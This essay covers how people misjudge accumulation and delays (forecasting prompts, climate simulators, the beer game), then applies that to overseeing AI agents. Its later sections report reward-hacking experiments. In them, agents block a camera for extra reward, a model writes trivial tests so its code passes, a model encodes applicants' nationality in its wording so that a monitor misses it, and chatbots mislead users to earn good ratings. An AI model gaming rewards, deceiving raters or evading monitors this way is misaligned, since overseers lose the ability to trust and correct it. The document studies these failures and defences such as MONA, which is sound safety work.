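In *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?*, Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan (2015) reported the 400-person experiment in which some participants answered an analytical question just before the store problem. In a conference abstract of the same title, they wrote that this "significantly" improved participants' chances of a correct answer, but in the published article they wrote "marginally". The gain was therefore probably small, and it was measured immediately after the analytical question.

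Another kind of prompt has people make a forecast before they decide. In *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024) showed people graphs of the total number vaccinated in two countries, each with 10 million people. Both countries had reached 2 million after 20 weeks, but the curves had different shapes. Participants had to say which country would reach 7.5 million first.

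The answer depends on how the curves continue. If they keep following the formulas used to draw them, an accelerating curve reaches 7.5 million in about week 31, a straight line in week 75, and a curve that is levelling off after more than five years. Someone who looks at the early weeks will favour the country whose curve is levelling off, because it started fastest.

In the second experiment, 545 people saw either these graphs or similar ones about views of music videos. Before deciding, some estimated the total for week 25, beyond the end of the graph, and others read off the total for week 19. The rest went straight to the decision. Forecasting improved decisions about vaccination (p < 0.001), while the improvement for videos fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). Forecasting helped most when people in the vaccination story chose between a straight line and a curve that was levelling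 off. In that case, 84 per cent of forecasters were right, compared with 52 per cent of those with no prompt.

Reading the graph made no significant difference in either story. This suggests that forecasting did more than make people spend longer on the graph, although forecasters did significantly better than graph readers only in the vaccination story. Forecasting helped even though many of the forecasts were inaccurate. Of the 42 people who saw an accelerating curve for vaccinations, only 19 placed its week-25 value in the correct quarter of the scale. Forecasting may have helped by drawing attention to the end of the curve. Nine per cent of forecasters justified their choice by the early or middle part, compared with 18 per cent of people with no prompt, and everyone who gave that reason chose wrongly.

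Making intermediate estimates also improved people's forecasts of coronavirus cases. But in both tasks, people were projecting a total they could already see. The vaccination problem has no outflow, so these results don't show that forecasting would help someone find when a store is fullest.

### Practice in a climate simulator

Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub assumes that people can apply what they know about one stock to another. Kumar and Dutt (2018), in *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, tested a similar transfer with a computer simulator. Students at IIT Mandi set the inflow and outflow every five periods to try to keep a stock on a target curve. They then received a curve on paper and had to draw flows that would produce it.

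Of the 100 students in the first experiment, 25 practised with two stories, one about blood glucose and the other about room temperature. Another 25 practised with two carbon dioxide curves. The rest played Tetris. Kumar and Dutt counted two errors: drawing an emissions curve shaped much like the concentration curve, and violating the conservation of matter, for example by keeping emissions above absorption after the concentration had stabilised.

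| Practice | Problem on paper | Copied the shape: Tetris / simulator (%) | Violated conservation: Tetris / simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose and temperature | Room temperature, rising | 96 / 24 | 92 / 20 |
| Glucose and temperature | Carbon dioxide, rising | 92 / 44 | 88 / 24 |
| Two rising carbon dioxide curves | Carbon dioxide, rising | 56 / 28 | 84 / 48 |
| Two rising carbon dioxide curves | Carbon dioxide, falling | 76 / 32 | 76 / 40 |

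Students who had practised only on glucose and temperature made far fewer errors about carbon dioxide. Those who had practised on rising concentrations also did better with a falling one. These results are good evidence that a lesson can carry over to a new subject or a new curve, at least for a few minutes.

Kumar and Dutt conclude that varying the subject helps about as much as varying the curve, but their experiment, with 25 people per group, is too small to establish that. Even the two Tetris groups differed widely on what Kumar and Dutt treat as the same carbon dioxide problem, with 56 per cent copying the shape in one and 92 per cent in the other.

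In a second experiment, with 90 students, a single round in the simulator produced no significant benefit. After practising on a rising curve, 83 per cent violated conservation on a falling one, compared with 90 per cent of students who had played Tetris. Students in the first experiment had two rounds with two different problems, so either the repetition or the variety may explain the different result.

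### Working out the total for people

In their third experiment, Kumar and Dutt let 30 students use the simulator while they drew. The students could enter emissions and absorption for a whole century and see the resulting concentration within two seconds. They ran the simulator three times on average. Of these students, 30 per cent copied the shape and 43 per cent violated conservation, compared with 60 and 90 per cent of the 30 students without the simulator.

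The simulator added up the flows, but students still had to choose flows that produced the required curve, which may be why so many still got it wrong. Students who ran the simulator more often did not make significantly fewer errors. Kumar and Dutt did not retest the students without the simulator, so the experiment can't show whether the students had learned anything they could use on their own.

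For a manager waiting for deliveries, the useful total is stock plus goods on order. In the beer game with constant demand, the best rule for everyone but the factory was to order enough to bring this total to 16 cases. A player who owes customers 6 cases and has 18 on order has a total of 12 (18 minus 6), so the right order is 4. A player who ignores the 18 cases may order 10, the usual 4 plus 6 to clear the backlog. A screen that displayed "12 out of 16" would make the right order obvious.

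Players might still ignore the figure. When Croson and colleagues announced the best rule, orders became steadier, but players gave outstanding orders hardly more weight than before. A computer that places the orders itself avoids this problem because it counts every case from the moment of ordering.

Automatic ordering still depends on someone setting the right target. If the widget retailer's deliveries slowed from six weeks to twelve and nobody raised the target of 8,000, the shelf would empty even though the screen still showed a total of 8,000.

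### Whether to teach the idea or supply the total

Teaching has the better evidence for a lasting effect, though that evidence is thin. The IIT course shows that teaching can produce a large gain by the end of a semester, and Lungwitz's participants were still doing better after two and a half years than they had at first. But fewer than a third of the original participants took part in that follow-up, and the effect of the lesson can't be separated from the effects of later feedback and practice.

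Supplying the total can reduce errors immediately, but people show little sign of learning from it. The students at Chemnitz who worked out running totals with pictures did no better than others when they went back to line graphs. This lack of learning doesn't matter if the aid is always available. A planning office can run a simulator whenever it considers a new policy, and a shop can leave its ordering to a computer.

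Even with an aid, someone has to decide which total to display and where the flow figures come from. A simulator can add up future emissions correctly and still give a misleading total if the emissions forecast is poor. People who understand accumulation are better able to notice when an aid shows the wrong quantity, and they can follow news about debt or emissions without one.

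## Judging AI agents whose actions have delayed effects

When an AI agent orders a company's inventory or maintains its software, a person or another system judges the agent's actions to train or control it. If this overseer must judge before the results appear, the errors described so far could distort its forecasts, and training could pass those errors on to the agent.

### Rewarding what an overseer expects

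Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Training usually credits an action for later rewards too, so an agent can learn that a step that brings a low reward now will lead to a high one ten steps later, even if nobody has told it.

The agent can also learn reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. Some hacks take a single action, such as telling users what they want to hear. Others take several, such as blocking a camera and then doing something that would have been stopped if the camera had a clear view.

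Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to prevent hacks that take several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods value an action differently:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

Foresight-based approval is a reward based on how much the overseer predicts an action will help later, not on the action's actual outcome.

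Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and earn 2 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the extra point to blocking the camera. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from blocking the camera unless the overseer thinks that is a useful step. This holds even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as they see no reason to approve of it.

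This protection also stops the agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer would probably have marked it down. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, so an agent can still gain by making its present action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for more capable systems. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect and correct.

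### What the experiments showed

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward if the tests were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it received less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

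In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the new text to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording. In one case it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

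In the third task, the game with the camera, an agent that counted only the present step's reward and the approval never learned to block the camera, but agents that counted rewards further ahead did. The researchers first calculated the approval from a policy that did the task properly, then added random errors to it. With larger errors, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but it could still do so without hacking.

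Approval therefore doesn't have to be perfect. But none of the overseers in these experiments was a person, and the errors people make about delays are more harmful than random ones. A random error may favour an action in one situation and count against it in another. An overseer who always forgets outstanding orders makes errors in the same direction, so more training reinforces the mistake in the agent.

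In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera game with approval learned from examples. One model estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of the hack, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. In the original team's data, the agent behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time with perfect approval and hacked 91.5 per cent of the time with ordinary training.

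Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so short training may explain much of the failure. An agent that seldom completes the task has also had little chance to discover the hack, so Heath's results are weaker evidence that the learned approval was safe.

### When outcomes influence the approval

If overseers forecast badly, showing them what an action leads to may help, but it brought back the hack when Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the loan task. They gave each rewritten application to a fixed model, let that model decide on the loan, and used its score as the approval. The agent was still learning from one step at a time, but it learned to signal nationality through the tone of its text, and the fixed model responded to the tone.

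They list six ways to set approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
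| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Prevents only hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| Waits for the real outcome | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The order of the list is based mainly on argument. The experiments with language models used the second method, and the failure in the loan task illustrates the fourth. Farquhar and colleagues leave it to others to measure how safety and performance change along the list.

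### Ratings before and after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) favour showing people the consequences before they rate a chatbot. When users rate a chatbot straight after a conversation, they rate what they expect to happen, and the chatbot can raise their expectations by misleading them. Liang and colleagues therefore trained chatbots on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

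In a test of this result, 200 people recruited online each played a customer in one of ten shopping scenarios, such as needing a television with 8K resolution. Customers asked a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half one trained on ratings given after the outcome.

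| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, even though one led to much worse decisions. For that chatbot, the first rating had no significant correlation with the value of the decision (p = 0.47). A decision's value was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

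Real people took part, but the products and purchases were fictional, and the only consequence was a message about whether the product was suitable. In training, the customers were simulated too. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, made the purchases, predicted the outcomes and gave the feedback.

The experiment shows that people's immediate ratings can be badly wrong about consequences. The raters lacked a fact, and a customer who had known the television's resolution would not have needed hindsight. The experiment doesn't show that the raters misjudged accumulation or forgot an action under way, because the task involved neither.

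Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight helps with single-step deception but gives an agent a reason to manipulate outcomes over several steps. Liang and colleagues try to avoid this by having a model simulate the outcome without seeing the conversation, so that the chatbot's claims can't distort the simulation. The disagreement depends partly on how far the overseer can trust the outcome. An overseer can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution, but in the loan task the outcome was a bad guide because it rewarded the use of nationality. When an action's effects take years, a simulated outcome is also reliable only if the simulation correctly models how those effects accumulate.

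### What human errors could do to approval

The experiments on delay and accumulation suggest three ways approval could go wrong. These are inferences from how people behave in other tasks, not findings from tests of overseers.

Overseers who overlook actions that haven't taken effect yet would favour repeated corrections. Suppose an agent orders parts once a day and the stock is 20 units short. It orders 20 extra, but they haven't arrived by the next day, so the stock is still 20 short. An overseer who forgets the first order will approve another 20 extra, and will mark the agent down if it orders only the usual amount. If the agent orders 20 extra on each of the four days before the first delivery, it will buy 80 extra units to cover a shortage of 20.

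Ordinary reinforcement learning would penalize the agent's orders for the later cost of storing the surplus they caused, so the agent could learn to wait even if its overseer never did. MONA removes the incentive to hack, but it also prevents the agent from learning to wait from those costs. The same problem could arise whenever an agent's action takes time to work, such as adjusting a heating system or asking a busy team for help.

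An overseer who relied on the correlation heuristic would judge a total by the current rate. Suppose an agent proposes two plans for a four-week software project. The table shows how many more faults each plan would leave unfixed.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Plan B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Plan A shows steady improvement and ends with a perfect week, but it leaves three times as many faults as plan B. An overseer who looks at the trend or the latest figure will prefer plan A. They would also approve every shortcut in the earlier example of technical debt, because each one speeds up the present task. People are fairly good at saying whether a stock will rise or fall when asked directly, so asking overseers "Will this step leave more faults unfixed?" may get better answers than asking "Is the work improving?"

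Delay could also lead an overseer to credit or blame recent steps for the effects of earlier ones. Suppose an agent changes a database setting on Monday and restarts the server on Thursday, and the website slows down on Friday because of the new setting. An overseer who rates the week's actions afterwards may blame the restart. With foresight-based approval, the overseer rates each action before seeing its outcome, so the error would come from what the overseer had learned from past cases. After wrongly blaming one restart, the overseer would disapprove of the next one and keep approving the setting that caused the slowdown.

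This third inference is the least certain. In the experiment with the imaginary arthritis medicine, people coped with a 21-hour delay, but they had only one possible cause to consider each day. An agent may take hundreds of actions a day, which makes the overseer's task much harder.

### Checking and calculating before approving

Unlike a player in the beer game, an overseer can take their time, inspect the order book, consult a specialist or have a program calculate the total. Farquhar and colleagues point out that approval in training can be slow and expensive, and could even involve a research project.

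In the parts example, the 20 extra units already on order cover the shortage of 20, so the agent should order no more than usual. This calculation uses only what happened before the new order, so the approval doesn't depend on that order's outcome. Simulating the agent's later decisions would be riskier, because it would move the overseer down the list towards ordinary reinforcement learning.

The overseer still needs reliable figures. An agent trained with MONA can gain by making its present action look good, so if it also keeps the order book, it may learn to leave orders out. Figures from the supplier, or from a log the agent can't edit, would be safer. Some stocks are also hard to measure, such as customers' trust in a firm or how well a team understands its own code. Overseers may also give a correct total too little weight, as players in the beer game did with outstanding orders.

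### Language models in the beer game

A developer could instead ask a language model to judge the agent. Several studies have had language models play the beer game, which at least tests whether they can manage delays themselves.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several inventory problems. In one, the model orders goods for a single period, after which any leftovers are worthless. People tend to order too close to average demand, but a few models, including GPT-4.1, avoided this bias. The same models did poorly at preventing the bullwhip effect in the beer game, so a model that handles a single order well may still handle a series of orders badly.

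In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) told models that customers would buy between zero and eight cases a week, with every number equally likely. Croson and Donohue had told their students the same thing. Each set-up ran 32 times for 20 weeks. The table gives the median variance of orders, with human results from two earlier groups for comparison. Medians are more representative than averages here because a few people's enormous orders pushed the human averages into the thousands.

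| Players | Others' stocks hidden | Others' stocks visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first group | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, second group | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Customer demand in this game has a variance of about 6.7, and the orders of a player who ordered exactly what was ordered from them would have the same variance. When others' stocks were hidden, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which reason at length before answering, came closer to that variance than the other two models and the people did. When stocks were visible, each still ordered more steadily than the other model from the same company. But all four models produced the bullwhip effect. On this measure they did worse than a simple formula that counts the goods on order, which produced no significant bullwhip effect (p = 0.37).

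Costs vary even more than orders do. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with teams drawn from more than 100 students. Many earlier models incurred about ten times the students' costs. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent, and a small model, Qwen-3 4B, cut them again by more than 65 per cent. In the best set-up, Qwen-3 4B's average costs over 30 games were up to 80 per cent lower than the student teams'. The model had carefully written instructions, shared data and limits on its orders, so this figure doesn't measure what it can do unaided.

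The same model could also give very different results in identical games. For the earlier models, the variation in total cost between runs ranged from 13 to 46 per cent of the average. These differences grew along the supply chain and over time, which Long and colleagues call the "agent bullwhip". Sampling a model's answer several times did not remove the problem, which suggests a weakness in how the model decides, not just random variation in its answers. Further training on the game and limits on extreme orders both made the models more reliable.

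In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model play only the retailer for 25 weeks, while fixed formulas ran the other positions. They tried nine ways of organising the model's reasoning. Having several copies of the model discuss each decision led to the lowest total cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 (19,400), but the highest with GPT-4.1 (54,700). Identical games can differ so much that chance may explain part of this reversal, but a developer can't assume that a method that works with one model will work with another.

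All the models named here are at least a year old, and newer ones may play better. Judging may also be easier than playing, because a judge only has to assess an order rather than choose one, and the developer can tell it how much is already on order. But a judge may make the same mistakes as the agent if both are built on the same model, or the same mistakes as people if it was chosen because it agrees with them. In a separate check by Liang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B preferred the same shop as most people in all ten scenarios.

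Researchers could test a judge by showing it a shortage and several possible orders, and asking which it approves. They would then repeat the question with more goods already on the way. A judge that accounts for this supply line should approve a smaller order the second time. From the size of the change, researchers could estimate how much weight the judge gives the supply line and compare it with the weights they have estimated for human players.
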